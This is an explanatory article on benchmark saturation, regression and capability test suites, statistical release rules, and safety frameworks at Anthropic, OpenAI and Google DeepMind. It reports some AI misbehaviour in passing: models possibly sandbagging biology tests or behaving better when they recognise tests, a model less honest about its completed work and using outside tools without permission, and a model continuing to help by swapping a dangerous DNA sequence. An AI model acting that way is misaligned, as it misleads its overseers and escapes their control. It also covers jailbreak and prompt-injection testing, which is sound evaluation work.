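# Benchmark saturation and threshold-based release rules for frontier AI models

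## Benchmarks, capability thresholds and release rules

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, decide whether and how to release a new model partly by rules of the form "if the model can do X, it needs safeguard Y". X is a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and Y is a protection, such as a filter on the model's answers or a limit on who may use it. Many of the tests for X are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Models have improved so quickly that the best now get nearly everything right on many benchmarks, which researchers call saturation. Saturation makes the release rules harder to apply, because a test that every new model passes does not help determine which models are dangerous.

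METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of threshold-based release rules in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve that had done so by December 2025. Nine of the twelve policies contain thresholds based on what a model can do. Most of them address the risks of biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research.

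### Benchmarks, scores and ceilings

Some benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions like this invented one, which is far easier than those in current use: "How much table salt does a chemist need to make one litre of a 0.1-molar solution: (A) 0.58 grams, (B) 5.8 grams, (C) 58 grams or (D) 580 grams?" The model picks a letter, a program compares it with the answer key (B), and the score is the share of questions the model gets right. Blind guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the useful part of the scale starts there. Other benchmarks consist of practical tasks, such as repairing a faulty program or breaking into a practice computer, and the score is the share the model completes.

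The ceiling is the highest score a benchmark allows in practice, and it is often below 100%. Suppose a chemistry test has 400 questions and the answer key is wrong on 20 of them. A model that answers every question correctly will be marked wrong on those 20 and score 95%. A model that scores 99% was most likely trained on the answer key. Headroom is the gap between the best current score and the ceiling. If the best model scores 91% on this test, the headroom is four percentage points.

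A score also depends on how the testers ran the model. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for smaller developers, includes reference scores on a test of laboratory protocols. Human experts scored 79%, and OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview scored 73.1%. But the testers asked the model each question 32 times and counted its most frequent answer, so a single attempt per question might have produced a different score.

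### From a feared harm to a safeguard

A release rule begins with a harm that the developer wants to prevent. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The developer then works out a threat model, a plausible path by which an AI model could lead to that harm, and describes the ability the model would need to make that path possible. That ability is the capability threshold, at which the developer says stronger safeguards are needed.

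A model crosses OpenAI's threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives "novices", people with only a basic technical background, enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. The help has to be meaningful compared with the tools anyone could use in 2021. The threshold therefore concerns what people could do with the model, which no developer can check directly because doing so would mean letting novices try to build weapons.

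Developers therefore choose a stand-in test that they can run safely and set a cut-off score on it. They treat a model that reaches the cut-off as one that may have crossed the capability threshold. If it has, the developer must put safeguards in place against misuse, theft or misbehaviour of the model. Filters and access limits guard against misuse. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who has them can remove the filters.

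Capability thresholds and cut-off scores are easily confused, partly because companies call both of them "thresholds". A capability threshold describes what a model can do in the real world, while a cut-off score is a guess at the test result that would indicate it. OpenAI distinguishes the two by calling the cut-offs on its automated tests "indicative thresholds", and reaching one does not by itself establish that a model has crossed the capability threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and can find that the model has crossed it, find that it has not, or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies and expert attacks on the model. The committee then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision. Some companies leave less room for judgement. METR noted that xAI and Magic put much more weight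 on benchmark numbers than the others do.

Suppose a company fears that its model could help amateurs attack small water utilities. It defines the capability threshold as enabling someone with one year of computing courses to break into a typical utility's network within a month, which that person could not do without the model. The company cannot test this on real utilities, so it builds 50 practice networks, each with a hidden flaw. Its security staff guess that a model that meets the threshold would break into about 30 of them, and the company sets the cut-off at 20 to leave a margin. Any model that breaks into at least 20 needs filters, identity checks on users and better protection of its weights before public release.

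The first model gets into 8 networks, and the company releases it without the extra safeguards. The second gets into 23, which is over the cut-off but may not be over the capability threshold. When the staff read the records, they may find that it mostly used old flaws that a free scanning tool would also have found. The opposite mistake is also possible, and worse. A model that already has the dangerous ability might get into only 17 networks in the company's own test, which is under the cut-off, and then into 35 once an outsider connects it to better tools.

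Developers know about this second mistake. OpenAI aims to test a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the best available scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), and even then it treats the result as a lower bound on what others may get out of the model. METR deals with the uncertainty by asking developers for two scores. The lower is an "early warning" score, below which the developer is confident that the ability is absent. The higher is the developer's best estimate of how a model with the ability would score. In the water example these are 20 and 30, and if a model scores between them, the developer has to look more closely.

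### The three best-known frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) use different terms for capability thresholds and release rules, and all three have revised their policy documents since first publishing them.

Anthropic's policy of September 2023 introduced "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require, and the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. At first the term covered both models and safeguards, as in "ASL-2 model", but since October 2024 it has meant only the safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and on December 2 Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, from July 2026, as current. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) retains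 capability thresholds, including for help with chemical and biological weapons and for the automation of research, but it uses ASLs only as names for existing protections. "ASL-3", for example, refers to the filters, access controls and security measures that the company maintains against weapons misuse. For future models, Anthropic found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid" and instead describes the safety argument a developer should be able to make.

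OpenAI applies two capability levels, High and Critical, in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High capability significantly increases an existing danger, while a Critical one creates an unprecedented kind of danger. In biology, helping a novice make a known threat counts as High, and enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one counts as Critical. OpenAI includes an area in this scheme only if, among other conditions, it can find or build tests that closely track the potential for harm. The published version of the scheme is version 2, from April 2025. The technology site The Next Web reported in August 2026 that a revision was under way (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The two levels were still in use that September, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra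 was the first to reach Critical, in cybersecurity.

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels". To set one, the company identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the smallest set of abilities it would need to do so. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) has such levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. It also has lower "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. The closest thing to a cut-off score is the "alert threshold", which may combine test results with expert opinion and is meant to be reached before the critical level. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level. If it is still distant and the risk is acceptable, Google may raise the alert threshold. That is reasonable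 if the original threshold was too cautious, but it also means the threshold constrains the company only as long as its staff think it is set correctly.

### The stages of a release

Releasing a model involves several steps. During training, the developer can test unfinished versions. Employees then use the model internally, often to build the next one. Next, selected users get access, such as a few trusted testers or vetted companies. Finally, the model becomes generally available, and anyone can sign up. Widening access in this way, with a decision at each step, is called staged release. Some developers also publish the weights, which is harder to undo than the other steps because people who have copied the weights can keep them and remove the safeguards.

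For a High capability, OpenAI requires security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before it gives outsiders access to the model. For a Critical capability, it requires safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. For High cybersecurity capability, it also requires protection against misbehavior by the model itself before large-scale internal use, since a model that is good at breaking into systems could get around the company's own controls.

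For misuse risks, Google asks for safeguards on a model's use only when outsiders get access, but for AI research abilities it also asks for them in risky internal uses. It may skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers, if its internal reviewers accept the remaining risk.

Anthropic made a similar distinction in 2024. Systems open to the public had to withstand intensive attempts by testers to bypass their safeguards, whereas access controls combined with monitoring were enough for systems limited to employees and sufficiently trusted users. A company can also pause general release alone. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release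 of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and their scores no longer tell them apart. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that a web search can't answer, came out in 2023 as a test hard enough to challenge AI systems, and models reached human level on it within a year, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. Researchers have since expressed saturation as an index.

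Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer, a publication on AI, that companies implicitly relied on low benchmark scores as evidence of safety, since a model that fails a biology quiz can hardly help anyone build a biological weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic both used GPQA in assessing their models' biological abilities. Once models do well on the quiz, companies can no longer make this argument, but high scores do not show that the models are dangerous either. A model that gets full marks in graduate biology may or may not be able to coach a novice through months of laboratory work.

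In the earlier example of the company with 50 practice networks, the third model gets into 48 of them and the fourth into 49, which is the highest possible score because a fault in the last network keeps everyone out. Both models are far above the cut-off of 20, and every later model will be too. If the company sticks to its rule, it has to put the full safeguards on every model from now on, whether or not the model could help an amateur attack a utility. If it argues instead that the test was too easy, it needs evidence from outside the 50 networks that the ability is missing. The test also cannot show whether the fourth model has a more serious ability that the third lacks, because their scores differ by only one network.

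## Regression suites that block a release and capability suites that inform it

How much saturation harms a release rule depends on the kind of test the rule uses. A score of 48 out of 50 is awkward for the company with the practice networks, because it needs a test that separates dangerous models from harmless ones. But a developer with 50 tests of whether its customer-service agent keeps customers' addresses private wants every version to pass all 50, and it doesn't mind that the tests can't distinguish between good versions.

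### What the two kinds of suite are for

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide for engineers, separates capability suites from regression suites. A suite is a collection of test tasks with a common purpose, and an agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. A capability suite tests what the agent can do well. Engineers fill it with tasks the agent struggles with, so the pass rate should start low. A regression suite tests whether the agent still handles everything it used to, so its pass rate should be nearly 100%, and a drop means something has broken.

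Once an agent passes most of a set of capability tasks, the tasks can "graduate", in Anthropic's term, to the regression suite, which engineers run continuously to catch any decline. Suppose a developer writes 40 tasks in which a coding agent must repair a faulty program. The spring model repairs 9 programs, the summer model 24 and the autumn model 39. The developer moves those 39 tasks into the regression suite and writes harder ones to replace them. It should also check the remaining task for errors, because Anthropic finds that when a frontier model fails a task in every one of many attempts, the task is usually broken.

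Regression tests also come from failures. In a separate guide to testing coding agents, Anthropic advises companies to start with 20 to 50 real tasks from recent work and to add a test after every incident in live use. The team that owned the incident writes the test, which stays in the suite.

How a task enters a suite affects later scores. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each of 1,000 tasks. The developer runs them once and moves the 900 or so that it passes into the regression suite. An equally good new model will pass only about 810 of those 900, so the score falls from 100% to about 90% even though performance hasn't changed. To avoid this, the developer should run each task several times before moving it and rerun the old model alongside the new one instead of relying on stored results.

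Suites built from past failures have the opposite bias. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on that model, includes a fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI had attacker models write these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. As the company acknowledges, the earlier models were bound to do badly on them, so part of the new model's lead comes from how OpenAI built the set.

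### One success or success every time

A model that attempts the same task twice may pass once and fail once. Engineers therefore run several attempts, or trials, and they can combine the results in two ways. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds, while pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each trial succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

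- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed, can give very different but accurate pictures of the same agent. If an agent succeeds in 75% of trials, the chance that it fails three in a row is 0.25³, or 1.6%, so pass@3 is about 98%. The chance that it succeeds three times in a row is 0.75³, so pass^3 is about 42%. With ten trials, pass@10 is practically 100% and pass^10 is under 6%.

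The formulas apply to a single task and can mislead if applied to the average of a whole suite. An average of 75% may mean that every task succeeds three times in four, or that three quarters of the tasks always succeed and the rest never do. In the second case, both measures stay at 75% however many trials the engineers run.

Pass@k is the natural measure when one good result is enough, as when a programmer can try several solutions and keep the one that works. It also suits dangerous abilities, since an attacker who can recognise a working attack needs only one to succeed. For regression suites, pass^k is usually closer to what people care about, because users expect an agent to behave properly every time.

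This matters most for refusals. In one of its jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave an automated attacker n attempts and counted the model as successful only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them, which is equivalent to pass^k. A model that has a 99% chance of resisting each independent attempt has only a 37% chance of resisting all of 100 attempts.

Small differences near the ceiling can therefore matter a lot in practice. OpenAI also tested Astra on prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. The defence's average success rate rose by less than four points, from 96.23% to 99.79%, but its failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. If every attack had the same independent chance of working, the probability of resisting all of 100 attacks would have risen from about 2% to about 81%.

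### Why only a regression suite should block automatically

A failed regression test is easy to interpret because the developer has already decided that the behaviour is necessary and has seen an earlier version pass the test.

A regression suite can block a change with little discussion, as an example in Anthropic's guide to testing coding agents shows. An insurer's coding agent has a file of standing instructions, one of which forbids it to copy the full contents of requests and responses into the system's logs, because they may contain personal information. Someone shortens the file and drops that line, thinking other protections cover the same risk. The change triggers the regression suite. In one test, the agent has to add logging to a page that shows customers the status of their claims, and it now logs the whole response, including a free-text note with a customer's name and phone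 number. It passes four of the five checks and fails one, so the software blocks the change until the line is restored.

In this example, a single failed test blocks the release. Anthropic notes that a suite of 20 to 50 tests may need a more lenient limit. An agent that passes each of 50 tests 99% of the time will still fail at least one in about 40% of runs.

Low scores on a capability suite are harder to act on because the engineers chose tasks the agent could not yet do, so a low score is not evidence of a fault. High scores are also uninformative once the suite saturates. The code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, because its one-step coding tests missed the model's gains on longer and more complex work. If Qodo had required a clear improvement on those tests before adopting a model, it would have rejected a better model.

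Automatic blocks also need someone who can lift them, because tests are sometimes wrong. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task that Opus 4.5 "failed" by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. The same model first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A researcher found that the scoring program rejected correct answers over rounding, some instructions were ambiguous, and some tasks could not be reproduced exactly. After repairs, and with less restrictive software around the model, it scored 95%. So an automatic block should stop the release until a person has read the records of the failed trials.

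### When a high score is bad news

Suites that test dangerous abilities are an exception to the usual movement of tasks from capability suites to regression suites. A high score on an ordinary capability suite means the model is ready for harder work, but a high score on hacking or virology tasks means the developer may have to add safeguards.

If the developer moved the mastered hacking tasks into its regression suite, as is usual for mastered tasks, the suite would block a release because the new model had become worse at hacking. If the developer reversed the rule so that success blocked a release, the suite would block nearly all later models, however well protected, because models rarely lose such abilities. The developer couldn't use the old capability suite to clear them, since a saturated test cannot rule an ability out.

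The developer can add the behaviour of the protected system to the regression suite by keeping the same tasks and counting a refusal as a pass. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) includes a test that works for both capability and regression. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, measures how well an agent can get around the checks that DNA suppliers run on their orders. An unreleased variant of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards scored 69.8%, slightly less than the 72.8% of the corresponding GPT-6 Astra variant. People have to judge what these capability results mean. On the variants with safeguards, SecureBio counts refusals, and the developer should want a refusal rate of 100%.

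It makes sense to keep running the capability version too, though a lower score on it is not always reassuring. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noticed that OpenAI's new models did slightly worse than earlier ones on some biology tests. He worried that they might have recognised the tests or underperformed on purpose (sandbagging). A regression rule that checked only for unwanted success would count such a drop as an improvement.

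A dangerous-capability suite still affects the release indirectly. Once reviewers conclude from its results that a model needs certain safeguards, tests of those safeguards should be able to block the release.

### How large a drop should block a release

An AI model's results vary from run to run, so a new model will almost never pass exactly the same items as the old one, and the developer has to decide how much of a drop to tolerate. Suppose a regression suite has 500 items, of which the old model passes 492 and the new one 485. The two models get the same result on 483 items, but the new model fails 12 that the old one passed and passes 5 that the old one failed.

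One possible rule would block the release if a statistical test finds a difference between the models. Only the 17 items that changed can count towards a difference. If the models were equally good, each of these items would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 5 would come up about 14% of the time (p ≈ 0.14). This is above the usual 5% threshold, so the test finds no difference and the release goes ahead.

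But the test has not shown that the models are equally good. The new model lost 7 items out of 500, or 1.4 percentage points, and the true loss might be larger. The standard error of that loss is √(17 − 7²/500) ≈ 4.1 items, or 0.82 points, so the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound is 1.4 + 1.645 × 0.82, or about 2.75 points. If the developer decided beforehand to accept a loss of at most 2 points, it has to block this release, because the results do not exclude a greater loss. Statisticians call this check against a preset limit a non-inferiority test.

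Under the rule that looks for a difference, a developer benefits from a weak test. On a suite of 50 items, a new model could fail 5 that the old one passed and gain none, a loss of ten percentage points, and still pass because the p-value would be 0.06. The non-inferiority rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must collect enough evidence to show that little has been lost, so a small suite is a disadvantage. For a safety property, the non-inferiority rule seems better.

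The non-inferiority rule can also block a model that is no worse than the old one. Suppose the two models are equally good and 17 items change by chance. The rule blocks the release if at least 11 of them change for the worse, which happens about 17% of the time. A suite of 2,000 items with the same rate of change would bring this below 0.1%. Adding items is a better remedy than loosening the limit, because a looser limit would also let through models that are worse.

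False blocks become more likely as a developer runs more suites. If each of 20 independent suites has a 5% chance of blocking a sound model, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Engineers who see false alarms stop most releases will probably start to override the blocks. The developer could lower each suite's false-alarm rate to 0.25%, which brings the total to about 5% but makes real faults easier to miss. It could also rerun a failed suite with fresh trials and block only if the suite fails again, which gives the same 0.25% rate if the two runs are independent. However, a rerun corrects only for chance variation in the trials, and it might miss a real fault that appears in half of all runs.

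A percentage also doesn't show how serious each failure is. The 12 newly failed items could all be clumsy summaries, or one could be help with a toxin. A developer may want to allow no failures of the second kind, but even a perfect score on 500 independent trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 0.6%, or 6,000 failures in a million similar requests.

### What stops each stage

In this invented example, the company with the practice networks could combine the two kinds of suite with staged release as follows.

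| Stage | What stops it automatically | What goes to the people who decide | Who may override a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Failures on tests of staying within assigned tasks and reporting work honestly | Practice-network results for the unfinished model | The head of safety, in writing |
| Selected users | Old jailbreaks that work again, or refusals below the agreed limit | Practice-network results for the finished model and the findings of expert attackers | The head of safety, in writing |
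| General release | The same tests on the exact version for sale, or a missing safeguard that the rules require | Reports from selected users and outside testers | The chief executive, after telling the board |

Nobody in the last column works on the team that built the model. Software engineering often separates these roles less strictly. In Anthropic's guide, a change that lowers the pass rate requires review, but the team that owns the change approves it. That may be enough for an insurer's logging instructions. A frontier developer faces more pressure to release, and a team that has spent months on a model is poorly placed to judge whether a failure matters.

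In the summer of 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, OpenAI introduced a check that could block a model from internal use. Before employees could use GPT-6 Astra, it had to go through this "blocking alignment evaluation process", as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it. Alignment here means how well a model keeps to what people want from it. Use of Astra was then restricted for a period before it became more widely available inside the company as a coding agent. Before public release, OpenAI checked that jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing no longer worked and had its newest automated attackers look for others. At release, it initially gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities.

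OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the capability tests used to assess the High and Critical levels from "additional informational assessments". Even the first group only informs the judgement of the Safety Advisory Group and the company's leadership.

In September 2026, OpenAI halted the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had regressed in two respects. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that it was better than earlier OpenAI models at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement carried by NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over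 security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

The bar evidently leaves room for judgement. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, Sol, in November, although Mowshowitz, citing the system card, points out that both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. This decline in honest reporting may have been much smaller than the one in GPT-6.1, but OpenAI clearly does not treat every regression as a reason to stop a release.

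A pass may also overstate a model's reliability, because a model that recognises a test may behave better there than in actual use. Old regression tasks may be especially easy to recognise. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. A few days after publishing the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revised it to stress that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

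### The regression in GPT-6.2

According to the safety summary in the system card, GPT-6.2 also became easier to jailbreak in some tests, and OpenAI then adjusted which high-risk requests both models refuse. Mowshowitz, who reviewed the summary, gave OpenAI credit for reporting this plainly and considered the problem partly mitigated.

Shifting the boundary so that a model declines more high-risk requests gives attackers less to work with, but it does not quite repair the fault, because biologists and security researchers may also get refusals they did not get before. A suite made up only of harmful requests cannot detect this, and a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Anthropic had the same problem when it taught its chatbot to search the web. Its engineers had to test both questions that called for a search and questions that did not, because testing only the first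 kind could have produced a model that searched for nearly everything. For refusals, the equivalent precaution is to test legitimate requests that the model has to answer, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra.

SecureBio found a related failure when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra. It received access on October 26 and ran its DNA-screening test on an early variant with the biological classifiers switched off. Classifiers are separate filters that can block a request or an answer, so without them only the model's own training could prevent a harmful response. The variant refused 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them under these conditions. In some cases it replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, but a user could have applied the same advice to the dangerous sequence.

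SecureBio notified OpenAI on October 30 and received updated versions on November 6. With the classifiers still off, the new version refused all of the requests. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model four days later.

A capability suite would not have revealed this problem. The version without safeguards did slightly worse on the same test than its predecessor, and the early variant scored only about three points higher on SecureBio's virology questions. A regression suite would also have missed it if OpenAI had run the suite only on the finished product. The versions with all their safeguards refused every request, because the classifiers blocked what the model itself no longer refused. SecureBio wants the model's own refusals to work as well, since attackers may find a way past the classifiers and a developer may switch them off for trusted users.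 A blocking suite therefore has to test each layer of protection with the others switched off.

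## How saturation is measured and what causes it

A developer that relies on a capability suite has to notice when its results no longer distinguish between models, and the score alone does not show this. Models that score 97% and 99% on a test of 50,000 items clearly differ, whereas models that score 60% and 66% on a test of 50 items may well be equally good. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in testing language models, therefore rejects any fixed score as a general sign of saturation.

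### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) distinguish saturation from stagnation in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. In both, the best models' scores are too close to separate statistically, but a benchmark whose top score is well below the ceiling has only stagnated. In that case, the models may share a weakness, or the test may be too small or too noisy to show their differences.

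Stagnation can end, and Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give an example in conference slides on the study. Models scored about the same on the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, until a new kind of model pulled ahead. A stagnated test of dangerous abilities might therefore still give a clear warning about the next model, but a saturated test can't because its scores have no room left to rise.

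This definition does not depend on human performance. Many benchmarks have no reliable human score, and a benchmark can still distinguish between models after they have all outperformed people. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of practical command-line tasks, has a stricter test for individual tasks. Its maintainers consider a task saturated when every model of the latest generation solves it in five out of five attempts.

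### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues turn their definition into a number between 0 and 1. They take the scores of the top five models from a public leaderboard and ask whether the gap between the first and the fifth (s₁ and s₅) is large compared with the chance variation in such scores. The calculation has four steps:

- Effective number of items: n_eff = n^α, where n is the number of items in the test and α lies between 0 and 1
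- Standard error of the gap: SE = √(s₁(1 − s₁)/n_eff + s₅(1 − s₅)/n_eff)
- Normalised spread: R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE
- Saturation index: S = exp(−R²)

The first step is unusual because a standard error normally uses the actual number of items, which corresponds to α = 1. Akhtar and colleagues use α = 0.5 by default to keep the size of a test from dominating the result, so a test with 400 items is treated as if it had 20.

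If the first and fifth models have the same score, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap grows, S falls towards 0. The study sorts values of S into five bins: very low (below 0.01), low (up to 0.3), moderate (up to 0.7), high (up to 0.9) and very high. A benchmark counts as highly saturated when the gap is less than about 0.6 standard errors.

Suppose a benchmark has 400 items, the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best scores 92%. With α = 0.5, the standard error of the gap is √((0.0475 + 0.0736)/20), or 7.8 percentage points. The 3-point gap is 0.39 standard errors, so R = 0.39 and S = exp(−0.39²) ≈ 0.86, which indicates high saturation. With α = 1, the same scores give a standard error of 1.7 points, an R of 1.72 and an S of about 0.05, which indicates low saturation.

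The table adds two variations on this invented example, each with the same gap of 3 points.

| Items | α | First and fifth scores | Standard error of the gap | R | S | Bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.5 | 95% and 92% | 7.8 points | 0.39 | 0.86 | High |
| 400 | 1 | 95% and 92% | 1.7 points | 1.72 | 0.05 | Low |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 95% and 92% | 3.5 points | 0.86 | 0.48 | Moderate |
| 400 | 0.5 | 53% and 50% | 15.8 points | 0.19 | 0.96 | Very high |

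Akhtar and colleagues compared the index under the two settings of α on 60 benchmarks. The values have a correlation of 0.92, so a benchmark that looks more saturated than another under one setting usually does under the other. But only 11 of the benchmarks (18.3%) stay in the same bin. The index is therefore more useful for ranking benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated. For example, MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems on which the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, has an index of 0.92 with α = 0.5. With α = 1 it would be about 0.14, which counts as low.

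Neither setting is obviously right. The ordinary standard error covers only the chance variation from which items a test contains. Scores also vary with the prompt and the software around the model, and adding items does not remove that variation, which is a reason to choose an α below 1.

However, the formula treats the two scores as if they came from separate samples of items, when both models answered the same ones. In the example, the best model fails 20 items and the fifth-best fails 32. If those 32 include all 20 of the best model's failures, the models differ on only 12 items, and the best model answers all 12 correctly. Two equally good models would produce a result this one-sided about once in 2,000 comparisons. If the two models have no failures in common, the same totals are much weaker evidence of a difference. Leaderboards usually publish only totals, so readers can't tell how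 much the failures overlap. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing the result on every item, which would show the overlap.

The index also does not test whether scores are near a ceiling, although the definition requires that. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the best model is always at the ceiling. LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions, gets an index of 0.99 with top scores of only about 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues describe as stagnation. In the last row of the table, the same gap between top scores produces a higher index around 50% than around 95%, because chance variation is greatest in the middle of the scale. A high index shows that the leading models are close together, but the ceiling still has to be found separately.

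### The study of 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues looked for benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They selected text-based benchmarks with clear scoring rules, public documentation and enough leaderboard results, and added some from the research literature to cover more languages and formats. A team of 23 researchers recorded the properties of the final 60, such as their age, size, authorship and known faults.

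Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 have a high or very high index, 14 of them very high. These counts use α = 0.5. Raising α to 1 lowers the index of every benchmark whose top scores differ, so the count of 29 could fall but not rise. Some of the 29 have presumably stagnated rather than saturated. The scores come from models released in 2025 or earlier, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and newer models will have changed the index of individual benchmarks.

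Age seems to matter, though the evidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Among benchmarks released within the previous 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. The average index was 0.51 for the youngest group, 0.52 for the middle one and 0.60 for the oldest, but this trend is not statistically significant. Age does have one of the two most consistent effects in a regression, which estimates the influence of each property while holding the others constant. But that regression is weak evidence on its own because it fits many properties to only 60 cases.

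The other factor with a consistent effect is the number of items. Larger tests have lower indices, partly because the formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as items are added, so the same scores give a lower index. In the table, going from 400 to 10,000 items moves the benchmark from high to moderate. A larger test does detect smaller differences, but the correlation does not show that models take longer to master large tests.

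Akhtar and colleagues found no detectable difference in saturation between private and public benchmarks, although many researchers expect a benchmark to last longer if its items are kept secret. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private (another passage in the paper counts eight). Even if none of those four had saturated, four benchmarks picked at random from the 60 would also all be unsaturated about 6% of the time. The study therefore provides no evidence that secrecy protects against saturation, but it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

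The comparison of answer formats is more informative because the two groups are similar in size and age. The 28 benchmarks with closed answers, such as multiple choice, were no more saturated than the 31 in which models write their own answers. English-only benchmarks looked more saturated than multilingual ones, but they were also 16 months older on average, which may explain the difference.

Benchmarks written by experts were somewhat less saturated than crowdsourced ones of comparable age. ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, remained unsaturated after years of use. This is weak evidence that expert authorship helps, since crowdsourced benchmarks are generally older and the study could not fully separate the effects of age and authorship.

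### Why easy items carry little information

When a model gets nearly everything right, most of its answers are no surprise, and a result that everyone expected teaches very little about the model. Item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing, puts a number on this. It places models and items on one scale and gives the probability p that a model with ability θ solves an item of difficulty b:

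- p = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))
- Information from the item = a² × p(1 − p)

The number *a* is the item's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use this formula to pick the most informative items for each model. An item is most informative when its difficulty matches the model's ability, which gives the model a 50% chance of solving it.

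For items with a = 1, the information is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% and 0.0475 at 95%. An item that a model solves 95% of the time thus provides about a fifth as much information as one it solves half the time. A developer would need about 526 items at a 95% success rate to estimate the model's ability as precisely as with 100 items at 50%. At a 99% success rate, it would need about 2,525.

The quantity p(1 − p) also appears in the standard error, so scores near the ceiling are more precise, but they hardly respond to ability. If a model's ability rises by one unit on this scale, its success rate goes from 50% to 73% on items it used to solve half the time, but only from 95% to 98% on items it used to solve 95% of the time. Near the ceiling, the effect that the developer wants to detect shrinks more than the standard error does.

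Hofmann and colleagues demonstrated this with HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose the most plausible continuation of a short text. They simulated a model that improved steadily during training. The most informative items were very easy at first and very difficult by the end. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) found a similar problem with actual models. By the standard estimate, a large share of items gave almost no information, especially about the weakest and strongest models.

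Existing benchmarks contain many items that nearly every model passes. *MMGist* (2026) ran 12 models on all 23,250 items in 18 benchmarks that combine images and text. For 49.7% of the items, the models' average accuracy was over 90%. These items cost as much to run as any others, and they push all the scores closer together.

### Mastery, contamination and repeated optimisation

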